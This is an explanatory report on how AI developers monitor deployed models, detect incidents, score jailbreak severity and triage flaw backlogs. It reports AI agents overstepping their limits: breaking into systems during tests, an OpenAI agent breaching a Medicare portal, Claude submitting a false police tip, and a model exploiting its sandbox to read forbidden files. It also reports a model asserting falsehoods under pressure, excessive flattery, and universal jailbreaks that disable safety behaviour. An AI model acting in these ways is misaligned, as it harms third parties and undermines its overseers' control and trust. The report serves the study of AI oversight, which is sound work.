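Some gaps affect every category. There are no trusted standards for what to measure or how, and companies share little about what they find. One workshop participant said it was unclear what the plan is when someone detects an anomaly, which is a gap in escalation. Another complained that incident monitoring depends heavily on what the news happens to cover. Human factors took up a larger share of the workshop discussions than of the literature, while security took up a smaller share. This suggests researchers have neglected human factors, but comment counts don't measure how much harm each gap allows.

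Claude's break-ins during cybersecurity tests do not fit neatly into any of the six categories. Nobody had attacked or misused Claude, so a team watching for attacks and misuse might have seen nothing wrong. A team that monitored functionality by counting solved exercises could have recorded a successful break-in as good performance. A developer that divides monitoring among teams by category therefore also needs someone to watch for harm its agents do to third parties.

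### Watching for known and unknown flaws

When a flaw is already known, the developer can specify what the monitor should detect. Anthropic knows, for example, that its models occasionally start helper agents with permission checks switched off, so a program can search every record for that setting. The developer can also plant examples of the flaw in the traffic and measure how many the monitor catches.

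An unknown flaw has no such signal, so the developer has to look for anything unusual. One approach is to watch for drift, a change over time in how the system behaves or what people use it for. Suppose a chatbot normally refuses 2% of requests. With 100,000 conversations a day, chance alone would rarely move the daily figure outside the range from 1.9% to 2.1%, so the developer should investigate a day at 2.3%. The cause could be a faulty classifier or a new group of users who ask about different things. Many flaws, such as the excessive flattery that led OpenAI to roll back an update to GPT-4o in 2025, do not change the refusal rate.

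Complaints can reveal flaws that no statistic covers, but they come from an unrepresentative group. A participant in the NIST workshops expected most people to ignore pop-up surveys, so most answers would come from unhappy users. Users also can't complain about an error they haven't noticed.

OpenAI has tried to use people's reactions without asking them to fill in anything. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how language models review past ChatGPT conversations from users whose settings allow it. The models look for conversations in which the user's mood gets worse, assess whether ChatGPT may have caused this, and rate the severity of any misbehaviour from 0 to 7. They then group similar cases to reveal patterns. In one case, a user asked for an Excel macro to delete selected data, which could have meant either certain cells or whole rows.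 ChatGPT assumed whole rows and didn't suggest a backup, and the user reported losing all of their data.

Conversations with a worsening mood were about twice as likely to contain violations of the Model Spec, OpenAI's rules for how its models should behave. As a further check, the judges reproduced known differences between GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 from the conversation text alone. These results suggest that mood is a useful guide to where to look for violations, but violations may still be rare in conversations with a worsening mood. If 1% of other conversations contained a violation, only about 2% of these would.

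The method is also weakest for flaws that please the user. A person who gets effective help with a fraud has no reason to be upset. In one conversation, ChatGPT polished a message asking someone for a gift card, which may have been part of a romance scam. The judges looked at it only because they took the user's pleas for money as signs of distress, which Sheahan calls "a fortunate catch".

### Why most alarms are false

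Even an accurate monitor can produce mostly false alarms when the behaviour it looks for is rare. Suppose a chatbot has ten million conversations a day, of which one in 100,000 is harmful. An automated filter that catches 90% of the harmful conversations and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones would flag 90 harmful conversations a day and about 10,000 harmless ones.

1. The number of harmful conversations is 10,000,000 / 100,000 = 100.
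2. The filter catches 90 of them and misses ten.
3. It also flags 0.1% of the 9,999,900 harmless conversations, which is about 10,000.
4. Only 90 of about 10,090 flags are correct, or 0.9%.

In general, if p is the share of conversations that are harmful, c the share of those that the filter catches, and f the false alarm rate, then

share of flags that are correct = pc / (pc + (1 − p)f)

For half of the flags to be correct, the filter's false alarm rate f would have to fall by a factor of about 110, to about pc, which is 0.0009% here.

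If a person needs ten minutes to check each flag, 10,090 flags take about 1,680 hours, or a day's work for 210 people. Most developers would instead add a second stage, such as a larger language model that reads each flagged conversation in full. If the second stage passes on 90% of the correct flags and 1% of the false ones, people have to check only 181 conversations.

| Set-up | Harmful conversations reaching a person | False alarms reaching a person | Correct flags | Time to check them |
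|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter alone | 90 | 10,000 | 0.9% | 1,680 hours |
| With a second stage that passes 1% of false alarms | 81 | 100 | 45% | 30 hours |
| With a second stage that passes 10% of false alarms | 81 | 1,000 | 7.5% | 180 hours |

At $40 an hour, the better second stage cuts the daily cost of human review from about $67,000 to $1,200. If the larger model costs five cents per conversation, it adds about $500 a day. But the system now misses 19 harmful conversations a day instead of ten, and each case takes longer to reach a person. The developer could catch some of those missed conversations by making the filter more sensitive. If the filter caught 98% of harmful conversations with a 1% false alarm rate, both stages would flag 88 harmful conversations a day, but the larger model would have to read about 100,000 conversations a day, and people would have to check nearly 1,100.

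The third row of the table is probably closer to what happens when both stages are language models, because they tend to make the same mistakes. If the filter flags a crime novel as a real plot, the larger model may do the same. A second stage helps most if it has information the filter lacked, such as the rest of the conversation or a list of the agent's actions.

The 90% catch rate is also hard to verify. The ten missed conversations are among nearly ten million that the filter did not flag, so a reviewer would have to read about a million of them to find one. In practice, a developer estimates the catch rate from planted examples, but real misuse may look different.

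Some searches are for much rarer events. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts* reports that Anthropic's search for cases like the break-ins found four incidents, or about one per 120 million transcripts. A filter with a 0.1% false alarm rate would have flagged 481,000 harmless transcripts along with them. At a rate of one in a million, it would still have flagged 481 harmless transcripts.

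How many false alarms a developer can tolerate depends on how it responds to flagged answers. Blocking every flagged answer in the first example would inconvenience about 10,000 innocent users a day, which may be acceptable if they can rephrase their questions. Closing their accounts or reporting them to the police without human review would not be acceptable.

### Three late discoveries

In August 2025 Claude's answers got worse for some users, and Anthropic took weeks to find out why. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* explains that, from August 5, a bug sent 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer inputs. Anthropic introduced two more bugs on August 25 and 26, one of which occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. On August 29, a routine change to the distribution of traffic made the first bug much worse,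 and in the worst hour, on August 31, it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests.

Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic did not open an investigation until late that month. It deployed a fix for the first bug on September 4, 30 days after the bug appeared. On September 12, Anthropic announced in *Model output quality* (2025), its public log of the incident, that it had identified the causes and deployed mitigations for each.

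The automated flags were the main failure. Anthropic's regular evaluations did not show the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also made human review difficult by limiting engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported. Nobody had a clear way to connect the complaints to particular changes to the system.

An overall complaint rate can hide a flaw that affects only some servers. Suppose that users normally give 1% of answers a thumbs-down, but 10% of those from the wrong servers. When 0.8% of requests go to the wrong servers, the overall rate rises only from 1% to 1.07%, which is easy to mistake for ordinary variation. At 16%, it rises to 2.4%. An engineer who compared the rates for each server would have seen a tenfold difference from the first day. Anthropic has since developed more sensitive evaluations and decided to run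 them continuously on the systems that customers use. It also added a check for unexpected characters, which are a specific sign of a previously unknown flaw.

The second case took longer to discover and involved a government. On June 19, 2026, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending without the safeguards that public models have. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, it broke into the Medicare statistics portal of another, Services Australia. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from documents released in parliament:

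| Date | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| June 19 | The agent retrieves public and non-public data | 0 |
| August 12 | OpenAI has documented the breach by this date, after a review of old records | 54 |
| September 10 | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| September 11 | Services Australia's staff notice the email | 84 |
| September 15 | Services Australia confirms the vulnerability | 88 |

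OpenAI must have recorded the agent's actions, because its review found them. Automated flagging failed first, since nothing alerted anyone to the breach at the time. Escalation then failed too. OpenAI waited at least 29 days before emailing Services Australia, and it sent the email to an inbox for tips from the public. Services Australia was also slow, taking nine days after the email to get the news to the prime minister's office. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records, but that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, still criticized the company's response.

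Searching old records is expensive. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Agent Review Costs Over $500K a Day* (2026) reports that OpenAI had 50 petabytes to search, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day. OpenAI did not discover until September 29 that its agents had also got into a New South Wales government website in June. Detection had taken about three months, but escalation was much faster than before, as OpenAI this time informed the state government after a 48-hour review.

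In the third case, Anthropic had told Claude Haiku 4.5 to make up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (Anderson, 2026) reports that on July 18, 2026, the model filled in a form on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, saying that it might have information about one of them. Anthropic told the police 81 days later, on October 7, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026).

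The automated flags probably failed here too. Filling in a form is normal for a browsing agent, so a monitor designed to detect hacking would have no basis for flagging it. To catch the problem, a monitor would have to detect that the form went to a real police department and that its contents were false. Enforcement would have been simpler than detection, because Anthropic could have blocked the test agent from submitting any form on a live website.

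Customer privacy does not explain the two delays at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026, since each case involved the company's own agents and records. Forlini reports that most of the 19 incidents OpenAI had disclosed by mid-October also came to light months after they happened. However, cases found by searching old records inevitably have long delays, so they are weak evidence of how quickly the companies would notice a similar event today. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring to all evaluations and all reinforcement learning, which would have covered the hospital data case from the start.

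### What a developer cannot see

A developer often has less information about customers' conversations, because many businesses negotiate "zero data retention", under which the developer does not keep what they send or receive. A law firm or hospital has good reasons to want this, because stored conversations can leak. Rao and colleagues note that even records without names can sometimes identify a person through the times and details of their activity. Summaries of many conversations protect people better but lose the detail that a reviewer needs.

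When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, it began keeping all prompts and answers for 30 days, including those sent through other companies' platforms. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* warned businesses that the rule overrode existing zero-retention agreements. Anthropic said it would not train new models on the data. One argument for retention is that some attacks are visible only across many requests. *Fable 5, why retention is the new normal*, from the newsletter trustedintelligence, gives the example of someone who sends hundreds of versions of a prompt, hoping that one will get through.

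Combining flags from the same account can also make a weak filter much more useful. Suppose a filter catches only 30% of harmful conversations and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones, and a reviewer looks at any account with at least three flags in 20 conversations. If the flags are independent, the reviewer will see 96% of accounts whose 20 conversations are all harmful, but only about one in 900,000 innocent accounts. In reality, there would be more false alarms, because an innocent user, such as a nurse who asks about overdoses every day, may set off the filter repeatedly. A developer could count flags without keeping any text, but then reviewers could not read the earlier conversations, and engineers could not search them for a flaw discovered later.

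*Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that Anthropic relaxed the 30-day rule in September after businesses objected. Its replacement, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, lets companies with zero-retention policies store the data on their own servers or with certain cloud providers. Other customers still need 30-day retention to use Fable 5.1 unless Anthropic has expressly exempted them, according to Anthropic's *Turn on data retention for a Workspace*. If customers hold the records, reviewers may need their help to investigate a flag. An honest hospital would probably help, but a company set up to commit fraud would not.

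Thirty days is also short compared with the delays of 2026. OpenAI documented the Medicare breach up to 54 days after it happened, and Anthropic told the police about the false tip after 81 days. The rule did not apply to those records because they were internal. But if a customer's agent had done the same thing and nobody had flagged it, the evidence would have been deleted before anyone looked. Keeping data for longer would help in such cases but would also increase the damage from a leak. A developer could ease this tradeoff by keeping records of what agents did on outside systems for a long time and deleting ordinary chats sooner.

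A developer that lets people download its model's weights may be unable to see how they use it. One workshop participant told NIST that open-weight models are "harder to monitor and impossible to retract". Companies that host such a model can monitor their own customers, but someone who runs it at home leaves no record with anyone else. Outside researchers have a similar problem with closed models because they can't read the developer's logs. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) explores whether public collections of real conversations could partly fill this gap. Such data can show how a model answers ordinary people, but criminals are unlikely to contribute their conversations.

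Some harms are invisible even to a developer with complete records, because they build up over months and no single conversation looks wrong. Suppose heavy use of a chatbot raised a person's yearly chance of becoming seriously isolated from 1% to 1.1%. Among a million heavy users, that would mean 1,000 extra cases a year, on top of the 10,000 that would have happened anyway. Nobody could tell which cases the chatbot had caused, so no incident report would describe them. To detect the effect, researchers would have to follow users for a year or more and compare them with similar people who don't use the chatbot.

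## Scoring how serious a flaw is

Monitoring, testing and outside reports give a developer many findings that vary widely in importance. People tend to call a flaw "serious" without saying which of four quantities they mean. Severity is how much harm the flaw could do if someone exploited it or it caused a failure on its own. Exploitation likelihood is the probability that an attacker will use the flaw within a stated time. Exposure is the number of uses the flaw affects. Priority is the flaw's place in the repair queue, which depends on the other three and on how long the repair would take.

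The way to score a flaw depends on whether it needs an attacker. For a hypothetical prompt injection that lets an attacker steal a customer's database through an AI agent, the score uses the likelihood of exploitation. If a travel agent program sometimes books the wrong date, no attacker is involved, so the score uses the failure rate instead.

| | Prompt injection | Date error |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | $1,000,000 per stolen database | $200 per wrong booking |
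| Likelihood | 0.01% per customer in 30 days | 0.1% per booking |
| Exposure | 200 customers | 1,000,000 bookings in 30 days |
| Expected harm in 30 days | $20,000 | $200,000 |

The injection is 5,000 times as severe as the date error, but the date error has ten times the expected harm. If someone publishes the injection and its likelihood rises to 1% per customer, its expected harm becomes $2 million and exceeds the date error's, although its severity hasn't changed. Expected harm alone doesn't determine which flaw to fix first. A confirmation screen might fix the date error in an afternoon, which is a good reason to start there. But a stolen database might bankrupt a customer, and that possibility is a good reason to give the injection more weight than its expected harm suggests.

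### Four instruments from software security

Software teams have a separate instrument for most of these quantities.

| Instrument | Output | Main inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) | Technical severity from 0 to 10 | How an attacker reaches the flaw, what access or help they need, and the damage to secrecy, integrity and availability |
| Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) | Probability of exploitation within 30 days | Published attack code, the type of product and weakness, attacks seen so far |
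| Known Exploited Vulnerabilities list | Whether attackers have already used the flaw | Reliable evidence of an attack, a catalogue number, an available remedy |
| Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) | An action | Exploitation so far, whether an attack can run automatically, technical impact, importance of the affected system |

FIRST, an international association of security response teams, maintains CVSS and published version 4.0 in November 2023. Scores from 7.0 to 8.9 are high, and scores of 9.0 or above are critical. Log4Shell, a flaw in a widely used Java logging program, became public in December 2021. It scored 10, the maximum, because anyone on the internet could use it to take over a machine without a password.

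CVSS is a poor guide to which flaws attackers will use. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, an essay in a newsletter for security practitioners, cites research finding that choosing what to fix by CVSS severity alone is equivalent to choosing at random. Part of the reason is that attackers use so few flaws. Risk Based Prioritization, a guide that Chris Madden of Yahoo wrote with other practitioners, counts about 220,000 catalogued flaws, of which about 1,000 were on the list of flaws known to have been exploited. If half of all catalogued flaws had high scores, fewer than one in 100 of those would be on the list, even if every flaw on the list had a high score.

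EPSS, which FIRST also maintains, is a statistical model that uses data on past attacks to forecast how likely attackers are to exploit a flaw. Its third version used more than 1,400 kinds of information. According to Resilient Cyber, it let an organization cover the same risk with an eighth of the repair work of a CVSS-based strategy. A fourth version followed in March 2025. Anyone with records of attacks can check the forecasts. If they are accurate, attackers should exploit about 50 of every 1,000 flaws with a score of 5%. The main criticism is that the forecast ignores how much a particular organization has to lose, so a hospital and a bakery see the same 5% even though an attack could do far more harm at the hospital.

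The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps the list of known exploited vulnerabilities. CISA adds a vulnerability only after attackers have exploited it, so the list gives no warning of the first attack. The list is also incomplete, and a competing commercial list from VulnCheck fills some of the gaps.

An analyst using SSVC follows a decision tree. In CISA's version, a flaw is rated "act", which means fixing it as soon as possible, if criminals are already exploiting it automatically and it gives them full control of a system a hospital relies on. A flaw that nobody has exploited in an unimportant system is rated "track", which means leaving it for a routine update. The analyst can see which answer led to the rating, which is harder with a score such as 7.4. But SSVC takes exploitation as an input and doesn't forecast it, so its ratings depend on the quality of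 the data behind each answer, which Resilient Cyber describes as incomplete.

US federal policy has moved in the same direction. A 2019 directive gave agencies 15 days to fix flaws that CVSS rated critical in internet-facing systems and 30 days to fix those rated high. On June 10, 2026, CISA (2026) replaced it with Binding Operational Directive 26-04, which requires agencies to fix high-risk flaws quickly and lets them defer lower-risk ones. The new deadlines come from a table based on SSVC. Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck reports that agencies have 180 days to comply, until December 7, 2026. According to the law blog Inside Privacy, CISA made the change because AI is increasing the number of flaws that people find and shortening the time available to fix them.

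### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

AI developers proposed a severity score for jailbreaks three weeks after the US government moved away from such scores for software. They were responding to a dispute over how dangerous a reported jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 was. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) announced that the company was drafting a common scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme. In July Anthropic published an early draft, called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS).

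The levels run from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. If the factor were five, one critical jailbreak would be as serious as 125 low ones. A grader gives points for four criteria:

- **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond tools they already have. The top score of 4 is for output that matches an expert's work or greatly speeds experts up, with severe consequences if misused. Unreliable output scores lower, because the attacker needs expertise to pick out the parts that work.
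- **Breadth** is how many targets, tasks or types of attack the same technique works on. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores 0.
- **Ease of weaponization** is how little skill and effort it takes to get from the technique to a working attack. A single prompt that works on the first or second try scores high.
- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker can obtain the technique. It is 0 for one that took months of specialist work or that a trusted reporter is keeping confidential.

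The grader adds the points and converts the sum to a level. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0. People can raise the calculated level but not lower it. They might raise it because one output is dangerous by itself (such as a previously unknown critical flaw in widely used software), because a fix is unlikely soon, or because the jailbreak is worse when combined with other open findings.

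Expected harm is a product, but adding points works if each point stands for multiplication by roughly the same factor, as with logarithms. If a point meant "three times as much", two points for capability gain and two for breadth would mean 3^2 × 3^2 = 3^4, or 81 times as much. The rule about zero capability gain fits this reading, since anything multiplied by zero is zero. However, none of the criteria covers exposure, so a jailbreak gets the same points whether the model has a thousand users or a billion.

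Anthropic wants to respond faster and more strongly as severity rises. For the most severe class, it promises to begin deploying preliminary mitigations as soon as it has confirmed the severity, but it sets no date for finishing the work. It is also setting up a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock. Anthropic's example of this class is a jailbreak that someone is already using to devastate power grids or banks. No points depend on whether anyone is using the jailbreak, so evidence of use can affect the severity level only if the grader decides to raise it.

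### Two jailbreaks scored

Suppose, for simplicity, that each criterion is scored from 0 to 4 and that totals of 1–4 are low, 5–8 medium, 9–12 high and 13–16 critical. These bands are illustrative and do not come from Anthropic's rubric.

The narrow jailbreak in this example gets a model to write attack code for one flaw in one brand of router. A competent attacker could write the same code in a day. The universal jailbreak is a long prompt that gets the model to find unknown flaws in almost any target, exploit them and hide the traces. A contractor finds it after months of work and reports it privately. The last column shows the same prompt after someone posts it on a forum.

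| Criterion | Narrow | Universal, reported privately | Universal, posted online |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Breadth | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Ease of weaponization | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Discoverability | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Total | 4 | 11 | 15 |
| Level | Low | High | Critical |

The last column agrees with one of Anthropic's examples. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the company rates a publicly shared prompt that disables safety behaviour across many offensive tasks as CJS-4 and, at the other end of the scale, a harmless database attack copied from common tutorials as CJS-0.

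Posting the prompt raises a jailbreak's level on this scale, so "severity" here depends a good deal on how likely the jailbreak is to be used. That makes sense for deciding how fast to respond, but it affects how to read a developer's claims. In September, Anthropic wrote that it had found no evidence of a "critical severity jailbreak" for Claude Fable 5.1. That could be true even if there were any number of high-severity jailbreaks. Depending on the real cut-offs, those could include a universal jailbreak that only testers know about.

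### Likelihood without a record of attacks

Ease of weaponization and discoverability are judgements about how easily someone could attack. CVSS uses similar inputs, such as how complex an attack is, but they did not make it good at predicting which flaws will be attacked. EPSS predicts this better because it is trained on a large record of actual attacks.

Nobody has a comparable record for jailbreaks. Evidence of a successful jailbreak is mostly in the developer's logs, and the victim of a resulting attack sees the malware but not the conversation that produced it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that Russian cybercriminals have already used jailbreaks, but a few known cases aren't enough to estimate how often jailbreaks are exploited.

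A single developer would also struggle to estimate how often criminals use the jailbreaks it finds. Suppose it has graded 20 jailbreaks as high severity and later learns that criminals used one of them. The true share that criminals use could be anywhere from 0.1% to 25%, at 95% confidence. With 1,000 jailbreaks and 50 known attacks, the range would narrow to between 3.7% and 6.5%, but developers would have to pool their cases to collect that many. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want their proposed clearing house to publish how many jailbreaks each model has had, how severe they were and how long repairs took. If it also recorded which jailbreaks had been used in real attacks, it could start a list like CISA's, which is easier to build than EPSS because each entry needs only one confirmed attack.

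Such a record would still be harder to use than the equivalent record for software, because the chance that criminals exploit a jailbreak within 30 days depends heavily on how fast the developer blocks it.

### Scores that fall without a repair

Anthropic measures capability gain against the tools available on the day of the assessment. In its example, a jailbreak that led a model to discover the Log4Shell vulnerability in December 2021 would have given attackers something no other tool could. Every scanner now detects Log4Shell, so the same jailbreak producing the same output would be rated CJS-0 today.

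There is a good argument for this, since blocking a model from doing what any scanner can do protects nobody and hinders people defending their systems. When Anthropic examined the report behind the Fable 5 dispute, it found that eight other models, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. Under a scale that ignored what other models could already do, engineers would have worked on fixing a jailbreak that gave attackers almost nothing new.

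The standard can change quickly. In July, Anthropic aimed to stop Fable 5 from finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models could not find. Fable 5.1, released in September, lets every user search source code for vulnerabilities. A jailbreak that unlocked only this kind of search could have earned points in July, but by September nobody needed it. Anthropic justifies this change by arguing that finding vulnerabilities helps defenders more than attackers, provided the model still refuses to write the exploits.

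However, a moving baseline hides any danger that all developers add together, as does the claim that a system adds little risk to what is already available. A developer could address this by publishing a second score that compares the system with the tools available on a fixed date, as in Anthropic's 2023 baseline for weapons.

An existing scale treats the spread of a jailbreak in the opposite way. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, from a bug bounty programme for AI models, calculates a score from 0 to 10:

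score = 10 × (0.25V + 0.15M + 0.3R + 0.3D)

V and M are the shares of vendors and models that the jailbreak affects, R is how easily it transfers to other subjects, and D is how dangerous the output is. Each ranges from 0 to 1. If a jailbreak spreads from one of five vendors to all five, V rises from 0.2 to 1, which adds two points to the score. On Anthropic's scale, the same spread could lower each developer's score, because attackers would then also have its rivals' jailbroken models. 0DIN's approach suits a clearing house deciding whom to warn, while Anthropic's suits a developer deciding what to fix, provided that developers don't all use it to justify waiting for one another.

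### Who does the grading

Barton-Cooper and Gleave object that developers grade jailbreaks of their own models, and the same objection applies to this scale. Forbidding anyone to lower a calculated level offers some protection, but a grader can still assign too few points in the first place. Capability gain leaves the most room for this. In the simplified version of the scale, a public universal jailbreak with a capability gain of 1 would score 12 and be rated high. If the grader scored the capability gain as 0 instead, the jailbreak would be rated informational.

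Barton-Cooper and Gleave nonetheless support the scale and want other developers to join the work and extend it to other catastrophic risks. They ask for a public rubric detailed enough for an outside expert to apply, and for a right of appeal to such an expert. A developer could overrule the expert only if its leadership approved, and each such decision would appear in published statistics. This remedy seems proportionate because it leaves urgent decisions with the people who can act on them, while letting others see if a developer habitually gives low grades.

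Resilient Cyber would prefer a scale that the developers don't control, since software companies that score their own vulnerabilities face the same doubts. It favours the AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) from OWASP, a non-profit organization known for its lists of common security weaknesses. AIVSS has reached version 0.8 and already borrows from SSVC's decision trees. The essay discloses that its author is a founding member of the project. The founders also include representatives of Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, NIST and the National Security Agency (NSA), so AIVSS would reduce the developers' influence but not remove it.

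A government could do the grading instead. CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), which the Washington think tank published four days before Anthropic announced its proposal, wants the NSA and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation to run a standing process. They would collect reports, reproduce each attack, try it on other developers' models and judge it on four axes:

- **Universality** is whether the jailbreak works for one prompt, for many in one field, or across several fields.
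- **Depth** is whether it works for a single answer, a longer conversation or an agent's extended work.
- **Unlocks** are how dangerous the resulting material is, allowing for what people can already get elsewhere.
- **Diffusion** is how many people can obtain or reproduce the jailbreak.

Anthropic's scale has no separate criterion for depth, and Fable 5 shows why one would be useful. The UK AI Security Institute's first jailbreak worked only on one-off questions, but CNAS notes that within days the institute extended it to longer tasks done by agents. A grader who looked at depth would have recorded that limit and known to recheck it.

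CNAS proposes matching the response to the assessment, without combining its axes into a number. Responses range from patching the jailbreak or correcting the safeguards more broadly to limiting access to people with a verified identity or cutting off public access. The government could also help likely targets strengthen their defences, which a developer can hardly do alone. Officials would need a public rubric as much as developers do, because although they have no product to sell, they can have other reasons to exaggerate or play down a danger. In June they acted against Fable 5 while the severity of its flaw was still in dispute.

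Anthropic concedes that any method of scoring jailbreaks will be imperfect. It argues that even an approximate common measure is an improvement, because developers had no agreed way to decide which findings were urgent and governments had no agreed way to decide when to step in. This is a convincing response to complaints about precision, but it doesn't address the complaint about who applies the measure.

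### What the scale leaves out

The harm from a jailbreak depends on the tools the model is connected to, so Resilient Cyber argues that scores should reflect what the jailbroken system can reach and what it can do without approval. CVSS has long let users adjust a score for their own circumstances, but the essay says most organizations never did, and it predicts the same for jailbreaks. A developer that sells a model to thousands of businesses can't adjust the scores for them, because it often doesn't know what they have connected to the model.

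The scale does not cover flaws that involve no attacker. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 is less honest under pressure than its other recent models. When a system prompt asks it to assert something it knows to be false, it complies more often if it judges the harm to be low. This flaw would be rated CJS-0, as would excessive flattery, because nobody has bypassed a safeguard and no attacker has gained a capability. During outside testing, the same model also exploited a weakness in its sandbox to read files it was not supposed to access. Anthropic rated that incident low in severity, but it could not have based that rating on criteria about what a jailbreak gives an attacker.

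A scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks is not meant to measure flattery. But if the jailbreaks in a developer's backlog have severity scores and other flaws do not, managers may attend to the jailbreaks first. AIVSS is broader and covers misaligned agents, but any scale built around security will be awkward to apply to a dishonest chatbot.

Expected harm is a better starting point for flaws that involve no attacker, such as flattery. Their likelihood is easier to estimate than a jailbreak's, because nobody is adapting to the repairs and a failure rate measured last month will usually still be roughly right. Severity is harder to estimate. Suppose a chatbot has ten million conversations a day and its flattery leads to a bad decision in one of every 100,000, or 100 a day. If reviewers can't agree whether the average bad decision costs the user $30 or $3,000, the estimate of daily harm runs from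 $3,000 to $300,000. To narrow that range, the developer would have to find out what happened to the users, because further testing of the model wouldn't help.

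## Deciding what to fix first when the backlog is too large

Scores rank findings, but people still have to work through them. A developer's backlog is the set of reported findings that nobody has yet resolved or formally accepted. Triage means deciding which findings in a backlog that is too large to handle first, later or not at all.

Suppose 500 findings arrive each week and a team can deal with 400. The backlog grows by 100 a week, or 5,200 a year. If the team always takes the oldest finding first, one that arrives at the end of the first year waits 13 weeks (5,200 / 400), and one that arrives a year later waits 26 weeks. If the team takes the most important finding first, the top 400 each week get prompt attention and the bottom 100 never get any.

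Ranking is worth doing because it determines which flaws stay open. But the backlog reaches 5,200 with or without it, or more if the people ranking findings would otherwise make repairs. At 15 minutes per finding, scoring 500 findings a week takes 125 hours, about three full-time jobs.

### Four ways to stop the growth

The backlog stops growing only when as many findings leave it as enter it. In this example, the team could get there in four ways:

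1. Fewer arrivals: 400 findings a week instead of 500.
2. Cheaper handling: a fifth less work per finding, so that the same people can deal with 500.
3. Repairs that close whole classes: 400 repairs a week that each close 1.25 findings on average.
4. Formal acceptance: a recorded decision to leave some findings unrepaired for a stated time.

A drop in new flaw reports is good news only if there are fewer flaws or fewer duplicate reports. A developer could also halve the number of new reports by running half as many red-teaming attacks, but attackers could still exploit the flaws it no longer found.

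Class repairs can be very effective, but they have limits even in software. SecurityBrief, a trade publication, quotes a comment that half of exploited flaws belong to preventable classes. The benefit looks smaller for curl, a data-transfer program that runs on phones, cars and servers. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, counts 81 vulnerabilities that the project confirmed in 2026. In *curl on OSS-Scanner*, he estimates that a programming language that prevents memory errors would have avoided 14 of them, but switching to one would mean rewriting the whole program.

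Accepting a finding also takes work, because someone has to understand it first. If acceptance takes a tenth as much work as a repair, the team could keep its backlog from growing by repairing about 389 findings a week and accepting 111. If each acceptance lasts a year, 111 accepted findings a week will come up for review from the second year on.

### Coverage and efficiency

The Cyentia Institute, a firm that studies security data, uses two measures to judge whether a team that cannot fix everything is fixing the right flaws. Coverage is the share the team fixed of all the flaws attackers later exploit. Efficiency is the share of the team's fixes that went to those flaws.

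Take a backlog of 10,000 findings, of which attackers will later exploit 500.

| Strategy | Fixes | Exploited flaws among them | Coverage | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose at random | 1,000 | 50 | 10% | 5% |
| Rank, with 30% efficiency | 1,000 | 300 | 60% | 30% |
| Know the future | 1,000 | 500 | 100% | 50% |
| Fix everything | 10,000 | 500 | 100% | 5% |

Coverage equals efficiency times the number of fixes, divided by the number of exploited flaws. For the second row, that is 0.30 × 1,000 / 500, or 60%. Good ranking fixes six times as many exploited flaws as random choice does, for the same number of repairs. It still leaves 200 exploited flaws among the 9,000 the team did not fix, or about one in 45.

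A cautious team that fixes more flaws usually raises its coverage but lowers its efficiency, because it works further down its priority list. A team can calculate either measure only after it learns which flaws attackers have exploited.

### What software teams manage to fix

Several studies have found that attackers exploit few of the vulnerabilities that are published. The Cyentia Institute's *Prioritization to Prediction, Vol. 2* (2019) covers more than 500 organizations. About a third of all published vulnerabilities were found in at least one of them, and 5% were both found there and known to be exploited. An earlier volume put the exploited share of all published vulnerabilities at 2%, so the estimate depends a good deal on whose records of attacks one uses.

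Newer figures are also low. VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026) counts 495 vulnerabilities for which evidence of exploitation first appeared in the first half of 2026. That equals 1.4% of the number of vulnerabilities published in the same period, down from 1.9% a year earlier. These percentages aren't directly comparable with Cyentia's figure, which is the share of flaws ever exploited.

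The organizations in the 2019 study had fixed 70% of the vulnerabilities with known exploits, at an efficiency below 20%. In the example above, a team with those results would have needed to fix more than 1,750 flaws to fix 350 of the 500 exploited ones. The low efficiency overstates the wasted effort, because about half of all patches fix more than one vulnerability. A company that installs a patch to stop one attack may also fix several flaws that nobody would have exploited.

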